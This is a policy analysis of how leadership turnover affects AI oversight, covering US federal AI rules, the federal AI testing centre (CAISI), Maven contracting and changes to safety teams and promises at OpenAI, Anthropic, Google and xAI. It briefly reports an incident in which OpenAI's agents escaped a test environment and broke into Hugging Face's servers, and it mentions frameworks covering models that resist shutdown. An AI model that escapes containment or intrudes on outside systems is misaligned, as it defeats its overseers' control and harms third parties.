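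By April 2026, GSA was doing some of this for USAi, its platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models. Officials told GAO that they were testing models repeatedly, partly to see whether new versions justified their often much higher prices. They planned to pay for usage instead of buying a licence for each employee, because they expected most employees to use the service little. They were also running reliability tests before awarding multi-year contracts. These steps give the official who handles a renewal some evidence to bargain with, although they don't show what agencies will eventually pay.

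The US Army received a proposal to license targeting software for the XM-30, a planned infantry combat vehicle, at about $300,000 per vehicle per year. Across the fleet, this would have cost more than $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army refused and began looking for cheaper licensing. Because the proposal stated the annual fee, current officials could reject a cost that would have fallen mostly on their successors, whereas a $1 introductory offer doesn't show them the later cost.

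### Maven: knowledge that moved into the contracts

Maven, a US military system that analyses images to identify potential targets, began in 2017 and has continued under several defence secretaries and three presidential administrations, counting Donald Trump's two terms separately. Google, an early contractor, withdrew after its employees protested. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over much of the programme and was running it when the Government Accountability Office (GAO) conducted its review.

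The Defense Department first funded Maven without clear requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials later found that they couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliveries that the contracts had not defined. They added more precise requirements and better data ownership terms to the follow-on contracts, and were adding measures of model performance. They also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before making larger commitments.

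Maven's approach probably worked for two reasons. The programme awarded contracts repeatedly, so officials had regular chances to correct earlier mistakes, and each correction went into a document that bound the vendor whoever was in charge. It also spread expertise across teams of software engineers, testers, security specialists and product managers, so it depended less on any one person. Robodebt had its own specialists and documents, but its most important legal advice stayed in draft or in another department, and nobody had to act on it.

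The evidence comes mainly from Maven's own officials, who have reason to describe their programme favourably. They said that staff needed more training on intellectual property in AI contracts. The Defense Department did not require anyone to collect such lessons, so other military buyers might not benefit from what Maven's staff had learned.

Maven is a success only in that its buyers remembered the lessons of earlier contracts. Good contracts do not guarantee good decisions about how to use a system. Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran in 2026. One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) relays press reports that, citing US officials, attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which supplies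 Maven's software, says there is no evidence that the software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

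## The record of government AI oversight through changes of leadership

Maven's lessons survived because officials wrote them into contracts. But most US federal AI oversight rests on memoranda and appointments, which a new administration can replace within months. Between 2023 and 2026 the government changed its AI rules, its oversight posts and the people in them at different times, so the dates sometimes show which change had which effect.

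### Rules and posts after January 2025

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, to write requirements for their use of AI. OMB issued its main memorandum, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. Agencies had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer. By 1 December they had to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affected people's rights or safety, obtain an extension or waiver, or stop using it. In September 2024, a second memorandum, M-24-18, set rules for buying AI.

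Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told OMB to revise both memoranda. OMB published the replacements, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it, on 3 April 2025.

| Requirement | Under Biden | From April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer in each agency | Yes | Yes |
| Council of chief AI officers | Yes | Yes |
| Annual inventory of AI uses | Yes | Yes |
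| AI that needs extra safeguards | Two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
| Testing before use, monitoring and human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Separate duty to look for and reduce discrimination | Yes, for rights-impacting AI | No |
| Chance for people to opt out of AI decisions | Yes, where practicable | No |
| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

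An agency that missed the first deadline gained sixteen months. Turnover among chief AI officers doesn't explain that delay, because the new deadline would have applied even if they had all stayed. The new memorandum also lets a chief AI officer exempt small, time-limited pilots from the safeguards.

The inventories were likely to survive because Trump had ordered the first ones in December 2020 and Congress had written them into law two years later. The chief AI officers are a better test of continuity, since Biden's order created their posts and the new administration could have abolished them. It kept them, perhaps because it wanted agencies to adopt AI faster and needed somebody in each agency to arrange it.

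OMB's consolidated inventory listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in December 2024. The latest update lists 3,611, according to Federal News Network's *Federal CIO Barbaccia leaving in August*. Officials evidently kept collecting the information after the change of president. But the total may have risen because agencies adopted more AI, reported it more fully, or both, and it doesn't show how well anyone tested the systems.

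### Departures among chief AI officers

The chief AI officers serving in 2025 included both holdovers and newcomers. Eric Hysen left the Department of Homeland Security when Biden's term ended, while Charles Worthington at Veterans Affairs and Zach Whitman at the General Services Administration stayed on under Trump. Veterans Affairs then lost its chief AI officer in 2026.

The federal government as a whole also lost its chief AI officer. Greg Barbaccia became federal chief information officer in January 2025 and the first federal chief AI officer that July. In February 2026 he took on a third job as acting head of a technology unit at the General Services Administration. OMB confirmed that he would leave on 31 August, and Federal News Network could not immediately learn who would replace him, even temporarily.

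Barbaccia left almost five months after the deadline for the new safeguards. Agencies should have finished their first assessments by then, but someone else would have to check whether they were any good. If the agencies' chief AI officers left at 28% a year, the rate that matches GAO's old median tenure for political appointees, more than a quarter of those in post when OMB set the deadline would have gone before it arrived, and each could have left the hardest assessments to a successor.

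Whether they did so is unknown. A researcher could use the compliance plans, inventories and waivers that agencies must report to compare agencies that kept their chief AI officer and agencies that did not. The two groups might also differ in other ways, since career officials are more likely than political appointees to stay through a change of president.

### Leaders of the federal AI testing centre

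The US AI Safety Institute began work in the winter of 2023–24 as a small unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It was created to test advanced AI models and help develop standards for them. Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

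| Leader | Time in post | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | Left soon after the change of president |
| Collin Burns | Four days in April 2026 | Removed |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | From July 2026 | Still acting director in November 2026 |

Reports differ on what happened to Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk relays a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic. Citing unnamed sources, Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Commerce chose Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process, so on that account he hardly took over at all.

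The centre lost little knowledge when Burns left after four days, but the effect on recruitment could last longer. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for a company that builds them, and they now know they could lose the job within a week because of a former employer.

Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) called his departure abrupt, but quoted a Commerce official who said that the appointment had always been temporary. If the official is right, Fall was only ever meant to serve briefly, and his successor would have had to finish any test programme that needed a year to produce results.

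Raman had been NIST's director for three weeks when Fall left. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026), and took office on 30 June. In July, Commerce expected to name a permanent head of CAISI "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that CAISI still had no permanent head.

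### Who gives the centre its orders

It is unclear who runs the centre, despite Raman's title. Around April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. The two officials were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with Commerce. By November, ABC News reported, the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

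If Kratsios and Cairncross were already co-managing the centre when Fall arrived, his departure changed less than the loss of a director normally would. But shared management would also mean that at least three people could have been responsible for a decision made in May.

Cairncross's office then changed hands as well. On 23 November, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would run it temporarily while Kirsten Davies, the nominee for national cyber director, waited for Senate confirmation. Clayton was already director of national intelligence, and Trump had made him "AI czar" in October. He also helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a coordinating group with no budget or legal authority of its own, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

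Barbaccia, Raman and Clayton each took on an empty post while keeping the job they had. Those posts would not appear in a count of vacancies, but an acting director who gives the centre one day a week can read about a fifth of what a full-time director could, and will probably rely more on what the staff choose to bring him.

### Effects on agreements, tests and staff

The clearest evidence of continuity is the centre's agreements with AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models. The centre kept both agreements and renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026, within weeks of Burns's removal, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the new agreements as covering evaluations before release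 and other research.

Fall spoke for the centre when it announced the agreements with three large companies, but he had been there for only a few weeks. Such agreements usually take longer than that to negotiate, so staff who were there before him probably did much of the negotiating. The rise from two companies to five doesn't show how much testing the centre did, because a company can sign an agreement and then provide a model too late for a thorough test.

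The centre's stated duties hardly changed either. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a name the administration was then considering, and found that a draft announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely the same. Slides by NIST (2025) describe CAISI as industry's main contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses nearly the same sentence, with "SI" in place of "AI".

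Even that small change could damage institutional memory. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" and not to acknowledge the term "artificial intelligence", according to Stan. An official who joins in 2028 and searches for the new term will miss the centre's earlier work unless someone has linked the old and new records.

In June 2026, White House officials directed the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while the government implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, names Cairncross as one of the officials and attributes the decision to concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally.

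The dates don't support blaming this on turnover among directors, since Fall was in office when the order came and stayed for about another six weeks. The people who gave the order had a policy reason for it, whether or not it was a good one. A stronger director might have resisted, but a long-serving one could also have agreed with them.

The halt may not have been complete. The centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the *Journal*'s report. Officials may have been more willing to publish findings about foreign models than about American ones. In November, ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

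Outsiders can't tell whether the centre's tests got worse after Fall left, because the government's halt cut off most of the evidence about a month before the change of director. Reports from before and after July would have allowed some comparison of how many models the centre tested, how quickly and by what methods.

There is also little evidence about staff. ABC News mentions departures from the centre but gives no number. CIO Dive noted in 2025 that key departures and proposed budget cuts had raised concerns about NIST's capacity, and NIST's slides from that June list acting heads for at least six parts of the institute, including its finance, legal and standards coordination offices. So the staffing problems began long before the three changes of director in 2026, and may have more to do with money and hiring than with those changes. The centre receives $10 million a year.

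### A second testing process

The June executive order gave part of the government's testing to other bodies, directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Companies may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an annotated text of the order by the Washington think tank CNAS, calls this a plan to vet advanced models, but participation is voluntary.

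Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI continue alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models. The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

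The agency that took over the work did not have steadier leadership. CISA had been without a permanent director for nearly 22 months when Trump nominated one, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*. Classification has mixed effects on institutional memory. The NSA is used to keeping records for decades, but a chief AI officer at another agency who inherits a system built on one of the tested models may never be allowed to read them.

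### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, kept working when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and took its present name in February 2025. By September 2025 it had answered to three technology secretaries. Its first director, Oliver Ilott, moved to a more senior post in the same government department, and Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director.

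The British institute has also had a change of government, a new name and an interim head, but its handovers were less disruptive. Ilott could still be reached, and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, stayed on after he left. The institute kept publishing, and in December 2025 it released a report on trends in frontier AI.

The contrast can't show how much steady leadership matters, because the American centre's budget is also only about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. With more money, the British institute can hire deputies who know the work, so losing a director need not mean losing the only person who understands a test. Legislation does not explain the institute's stability, since the institute is part of a ministry and a minister could close it.

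The European Union's AI Office has a basis in law, the AI Act, which gives it powers over developers of general-purpose models, including requesting information and, from August 2026, seeking fines. Lucilla Sioli, who became its first head in 2024, had already run the European Commission directorate it grew from.

A law can be changed, but more people must agree to the change than for an executive memorandum. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. It needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, who could demand amendments in public. The US Office of Management and Budget postponed the American deadline by sixteen months in a single memorandum. This difference would remain even if the officials overseeing AI on both sides were replaced.

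### Turnover, elections or career staff

The retreat from Biden's rules resulted mostly from the 2024 election. Republicans had promised in their platform to repeal his executive order, and Trump did so on his first day. This may have weakened oversight, but it was a policy change by an elected government, not a failure of institutional memory. OMB evidently knew what the old memorandum contained, because it kept large parts of it.

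Elections explain the events of 2026 less well. The centre lost two directors and gained an acting one under the same president and commerce secretary. Turnover is a more plausible cause of harm in this case, but uncertainty over policy could have caused both the turnover and any loss of output. Axios reported that the post was becoming vacant while the administration was still debating what to do about AI standards and oversight. A government that hasn't decided what it wants a testing centre to do will find it hard to choose a director, and good candidates may not want the job.

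Career staff probably did the work that continued while leaders changed, which included updating the inventories, maintaining the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and assessing GLM-5.2. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes largely from the government's own announcements. These cover signed agreements and completed reports, but would not cover a test that never started because the acting director had no time to approve it.

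Without a director, staff can still run an evaluation, but they can't easily refuse a White House order to keep it secret or ask Congress for more money than the president has requested. If the lack of a permanent head did damage the centre, it is more likely to have hurt its independence and budget than the technical quality of its tests.

The midterm elections of November 2026 may produce better evidence. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Their committee chairs can then call hearings, subpoena records and propose a larger budget for the centre. They could also try to establish the centre in law, though a bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Trump will still choose the officials who oversee AI, but a Democratic Senate will decide on any nominations still open for CISA and the national cyber director's office. A contested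 nomination could keep an acting head in either post for longer.

Hearings would also test how far officials can be held responsible after these handovers. A committee asking why the centre stopped publishing would normally start with its director, but Fall has left, and Raman took office at NIST three weeks after the *Journal* reported the decision.

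## The record of AI companies through changes of safety leadership

Collin Burns, who spent at most four days in charge of the US government's testing centre, had earlier worked on safety at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) listed him among eight researchers who left the company after the two leaders of its main team for long-term safety resigned. AI companies can reorganise safety work quickly, without legislative approval or a public memorandum. But they publish promises about how they will test and limit their models, so outsiders can check what happened to a promise after its sponsor left.

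### OpenAI's safety teams and their heads

Since 2023 OpenAI has had four teams concerned with very advanced AI. Superalignment looked for ways to control systems far more capable than people. AGI Readiness studied how the company and society could prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work as well as people. Mission Alignment promoted the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Preparedness measured whether models could help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. The table also includes the safety systems department, whose head came to oversee the Preparedness evaluations.

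| Team | Head | Start | End | Successor or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 | May 2024 | Both left and OpenAI dissolved the team; John Schulman took over the work until August 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | Unclear | October 2024 | Brundage left and OpenAI divided the work among other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 | February 2026 | Staff moved to other teams; Achiam became chief futurist |
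| Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | October 2023 | July 2024 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela |
| Preparedness | Candela | July 2024 | About April 2025 | No publicly named head until February 2026 |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | February 2026 | Unclear | OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether the team still exists |
| Safety systems | Lilian Weng | Before 2024 | 2024 | Johannes Heidecke |
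| Safety systems | Heidecke | 2024 | July 2026 | Saachi Jain, at first as interim head |

OpenAI's first two heads of Preparedness each held the post for less than a year. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was advertising the post in December 2025. It called Mądry the previous head although Candela had followed him, so someone reconstructing the history from the press could easily miss a handover. Mądry, Candela and Achiam all moved to other jobs inside OpenAI, where a successor could still ask them questions.

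Leike and Brundage left OpenAI for different reasons. Leike complained that safety had lost out to new products, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Brundage, whose departure Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wanted to do policy research more independently.

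Heidecke left in July 2026 as part of a larger reorganisation. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Heidecke had run safety systems for two years but had worked at OpenAI since 2021, so the company lost someone with five years of experience there. Stan describes Glaese's role as newly created, though Weng had held almost the same title in 2024. The reorganisation was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

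### Whether Preparedness still exists

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for biological risk, cybersecurity and other subjects to senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report and OpenAI's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

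According to both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team, which matters most for dangers that combine several subjects. Suppose a model falls just below the thresholds for cyberattacks and for improving AI systems. Each specialist could reasonably pass it, but someone who looked at both results might worry that the model could steal computing power and use it to train a better version of itself.

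Constantin concludes that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI could answer that Jain does, although she is also responsible for the rest of the company's safety work. It would help to know who writes the combined assessment before a launch, and whether that person also worked on the previous one.

### Three written promises at OpenAI

When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over four years. This amount was fixed and would not grow as OpenAI acquired more computing power. If the company had 100 units in 2023 and 500 two years later, the promise would still have covered 20 units, or 4% of the new total. OpenAI did not publish a way of counting the computing power that went toward the promise.

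Leike wrote after resigning, in a thread that Lawfare quotes, that the team had been "struggling for compute" in its last months. Fortune reported in the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never came close to providing the promised 20%. OpenAI was therefore failing to keep the promise while both of its sponsors were still in their jobs, and that failure helped drive at least one of them out. OpenAI then dissolved the team with more than three of the four years left.

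The other two promises come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company tests for catastrophic risks and what it must do about the results. Mądry led the team when the first version came out in December 2023. The second version came out in April 2025, nine months after OpenAI reassigned him.

In the first version, OpenAI promised to test both the model its customers would use and copies without safeguards that it had trained further for a particular misuse, since a thief or a determined customer might do the same. The second version requires tests of such copies only when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to retrain it on their own computers. OpenAI kept this narrower promise by running such tests before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

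One argument for the change is that outsiders can't freely retrain a model that stays on OpenAI's servers. But Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that OpenAI's own list of changes to the framework omitted this one. A new head of Preparedness who read the second version and its list of changes would not learn that the company had promised the wider test.

The third promise set a threshold for release. Under the first version, OpenAI scored each model's risk after taking safeguards into account, and could release only models that scored "medium" or lower. Under the second, it can release a model with "high" capability if the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The practical difference may be small. A model that could explain how to make a dangerous virus, but reliably refuses, might have scored "medium" under the old rule and could pass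 under the new one. But the new rule leaves more to the judgment of whoever decides that the safeguards are sufficient, because it doesn't require a score of "medium" or lower.

The second version also removed persuasion from the risks that could block a release. It allows OpenAI to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

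OpenAI kept using the revised framework as its overseers changed. When it hired Scandinaro after months without a named head of Preparedness, it had just disclosed a "high" cybersecurity rating for a new coding model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Its August 2026 statement about Preparedness covers the same three subjects that the revised framework tracks.

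Stronger evidence comes from decisions in which OpenAI gave something up. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that the company halted training of an advanced model in August 2026 over security and alignment concerns. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra around the start of October because the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests. Both decisions came after Heidecke's exit and the reported end of Preparedness.

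Lawfare argued in 2024 that the best explanation for Superalignment's end was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI cancelling a launch. But the company may have become more careful only after July 2026, when it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

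### A resignation and three dismissals

David Robinson's resignation became public on 3 October 2026, within days of OpenAI's dismissal of three other safety researchers. The two events had separate causes. Robinson left by choice and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*.

An OpenAI employee who quit had previously led transparency work on its safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He wrote that the company had thrived by trial and error, and that its failures would do more damage as its models became more capable. His main example was OpenAI's failure to keep its AI under control during testing. He praised his former colleagues and blamed the rush from one launch to the next, rather than incompetence, because he thought it left them too little time for care. If he is right, replacing the people in charge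 would not help much.

Robinson's model for AI companies is the nuclear power plant, with its "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). These are meant to prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Redundancy would also help with turnover, since a safeguard that two people understand can survive the departure of either. The comparison is weaker on procedures. Reactor operators can have decades to refine their instructions for much the same design, whereas an AI company may replace a model within a year.

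OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni said he believed the company had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* dates the dismissals to the week before the three published their letter on 8 October.

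The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a rule about information while doing useful safety work. Korbak had dealt with METR, the organisation OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. According to him, OpenAI said it fired him for the way he communicated with METR and gave no further details. Whoever takes over communicating with METR may not know what OpenAI objected to, and will probably share less to be safe. OpenAI could prevent this by explaining the rule clearly to its staff, even if it never discusses the case in public.

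Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. The letter urged OpenAI to preserve that ability and to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. It is too early to tell what will happen to these promises, which have now lost three of their advocates inside OpenAI.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic has had steadier leadership. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable, and a designated officer is responsible for carrying it out. Co-founder Sam McCandlish was the first to hold that role, and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, took over in October 2024.

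The policy has changed anyway. In its first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test a model again after every three months of further training and similar improvements, or sooner if the computing power behind it had grown enough. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months and disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late. In February 2026 it dropped a much more important promise, to pause training a more dangerous model if the necessary safeguards were not ready. Kaplan publicly defended that decision, arguing that stopping while competitors carried on would help nobody. He had been at Anthropic since it was founded, so forgetting the reasons for the promise can't explain why the company dropped it.

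Two weeks earlier, Mrinank Sharma had resigned as leader of Anthropic's safeguards research team. Tech Brew (2026) reports that he described constant pressure to set aside what matters most, and that he planned to study poetry. His concerns went beyond AI, and the timing doesn't show that he left because of the policy.

Google's AI safety rules have both loosened and tightened under the same leaders. Demis Hassabis has led Google DeepMind since he co-founded it in 2010, and in 2025 another co-founder, Shane Legg, led its council on AGI safety. Google's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. The February 2025 version omitted these figures. The September 2025 version was stricter in other respects, adding harmful manipulation to the risks covered and more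 material on models that might resist being shut down.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final one within three months. It took six. CNN reported in January 2026 that the head of product safety and two other safety employees had left, and by February half of the company's twelve founders had gone. Musk himself remained in charge.

| Company | Promise | What happened | Was its main sponsor still in charge? |
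|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A fifth of 2023 computing power for Superalignment | Not delivered, then dropped | Yes, until the team was dissolved |
| OpenAI | Tests on copies trained for misuse | Narrowed, April 2025 | No |
| OpenAI | Release only at "medium" risk or lower | Changed, April 2025 | No |
| Anthropic | Tests every three months | Lengthened to six, October 2024 | Replaced by another founder at the same time |
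| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards are not ready | Dropped, February 2026 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Stated intervals between tests | Figures removed, February 2025 | Yes |
| xAI | Final framework by May 2025 | Published three months late | Yes |

Only two of the changes clearly followed the departure of a promise's sponsor, which suggests that departures weren't the main reason promises weakened. Competition better explains several of the changes, especially since three companies with very different turnover all relaxed their testing rules within about seven months. But the table includes only promises that a company changed or missed, so it can't show how many survived or whether a departure makes survival less likely.

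### Trustees and directors

Safety heads work for the companies they oversee. Some companies have also created more independent bodies, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors, and the number they elect is meant to grow to a majority.

Under the Trust's rules, as Anthropic described them in September 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. Terms this short seem likely to create the horizon problem, but a trustee who wants another term has to satisfy the other trustees instead of Anthropic's managers, which should make it easier to disagree with the company. A large enough majority of stockholders can still change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

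Two of the five original trustees left within about seven months of that announcement. Jason Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with the policy work of RAND, the research organisation he ran. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute. The Trust did not add a trustee until Richard Fontaine joined in June 2025. It still chose two directors in the meantime, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, though it might have acted faster with five trustees.

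OpenAI's board had greater formal power in November 2023, when four of its directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Employees threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors then lost their seats. None had reached the end of a term, and a longer term would not have kept them on the board. OpenAI later set up a safety and security committee of the board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, became its chair in September 2024 and stayed on through the company's restructuring in October 2025.

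Google relied mostly on internal councils run by executives. In 2019 it appointed an outside advisory council on AI, then abolished it nine days later after employees objected to one member.

### Other explanations for the departures

Some of these exits would have happened anyway, because people change jobs often in a fast-growing industry. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 67% of OpenAI's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic and 78% at Google DeepMind. At OpenAI's rate, a group of 30 people would lose about four in eight months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance team in April 2024, told Fortune that about 14 of some 30 people working on AGI safety had left that year. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company and his figure is an estimate, but it would have to be very wrong for ordinary turnover to explain the departures.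 It also covers a few unusually turbulent months, so it is weak evidence about the years since.

The mergers could also be sound management. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can find problems before it is finished, when they are easier to fix. But one executive then answers for both research progress and safety, and may neglect safety. In Mani and Mukand's model, officials put too much effort into the task whose results others can judge more easily, and a new AI model is easier to judge than an accident that didn't happen. OpenAI's halted training run and cancelled launch are early evidence against such neglect, but they came just after the Hugging Face incident had made safety failures highly visible.

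Safety staff who leave one AI developer often take their expertise to another. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, partly over safety according to Fortune, and co-founded Anthropic the next year. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning from OpenAI, Schulman followed in August 2024, and Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Researchers can take general skills with them, such as how to design a test for dangerous knowledge. But the reasons a former employer accepted a particular weakness in a model are usually confidential and of little use elsewhere. The industry can therefore become better at safety while a single deployment loses the person who understood it best.

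News coverage probably exaggerates the turnover, because reporters write about safety researchers who resign and rarely about those who stay. It also groups together people with quite different complaints. In the week that Sharma left Anthropic, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, as Tech Brew reported. Her objection was serious, but it had nothing to do with whether anyone was still testing models for catastrophic risks.

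The chief executives, who make the final decisions, have mostly stayed. Altman has led OpenAI since 2019, apart from five days in November 2023, and Amodei has led Anthropic since 2021. Long tenure should give both a reason to care about failures several years away. When a head of safety leaves, the chief executive who heard that person's warnings is usually still there and can't plausibly claim to the successor that nobody knew about the problems.

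## Ways to keep knowledge and responsibility in place, and how well they work

Most organisations can't rely on a long-serving chief executive to remember what a departed head of safety warned about, because their overseers change at every level. They can preserve what overseers knew, give overseers a stake in later results, require someone to review old decisions, or protect overseers from dismissal. A measure that does one of these things may do nothing for the others. For example, a deferred bonus won't help a successor learn why the last minister chose a particular threshold.

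### When turnover helps an organisation learn

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, built a simulation in which some turnover helps, even though keeping people in post for longer is the obvious way to avoid losing knowledge. Reality in the simulation consists of 30 statements, each true or false. Each of the 50 employees believes a given statement is true, believes it is false, or has no opinion. The organisation also has an official view, which March calls the code and which starts blank.

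In every round, an employee who disagrees with the code about a fact adopts the official view with a fixed probability, the rate of socialisation. The organisation meanwhile updates the code by learning from the employees who are right about more facts than the code is. Let k be the number of these employees who disagree with the code about a fact minus the number who agree. If k is positive, the chance that the code changes is

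1 − (1 − p)^k

where p measures how readily the organisation learns. With p at 0.5 and a majority of three, the chance is 87.5%.

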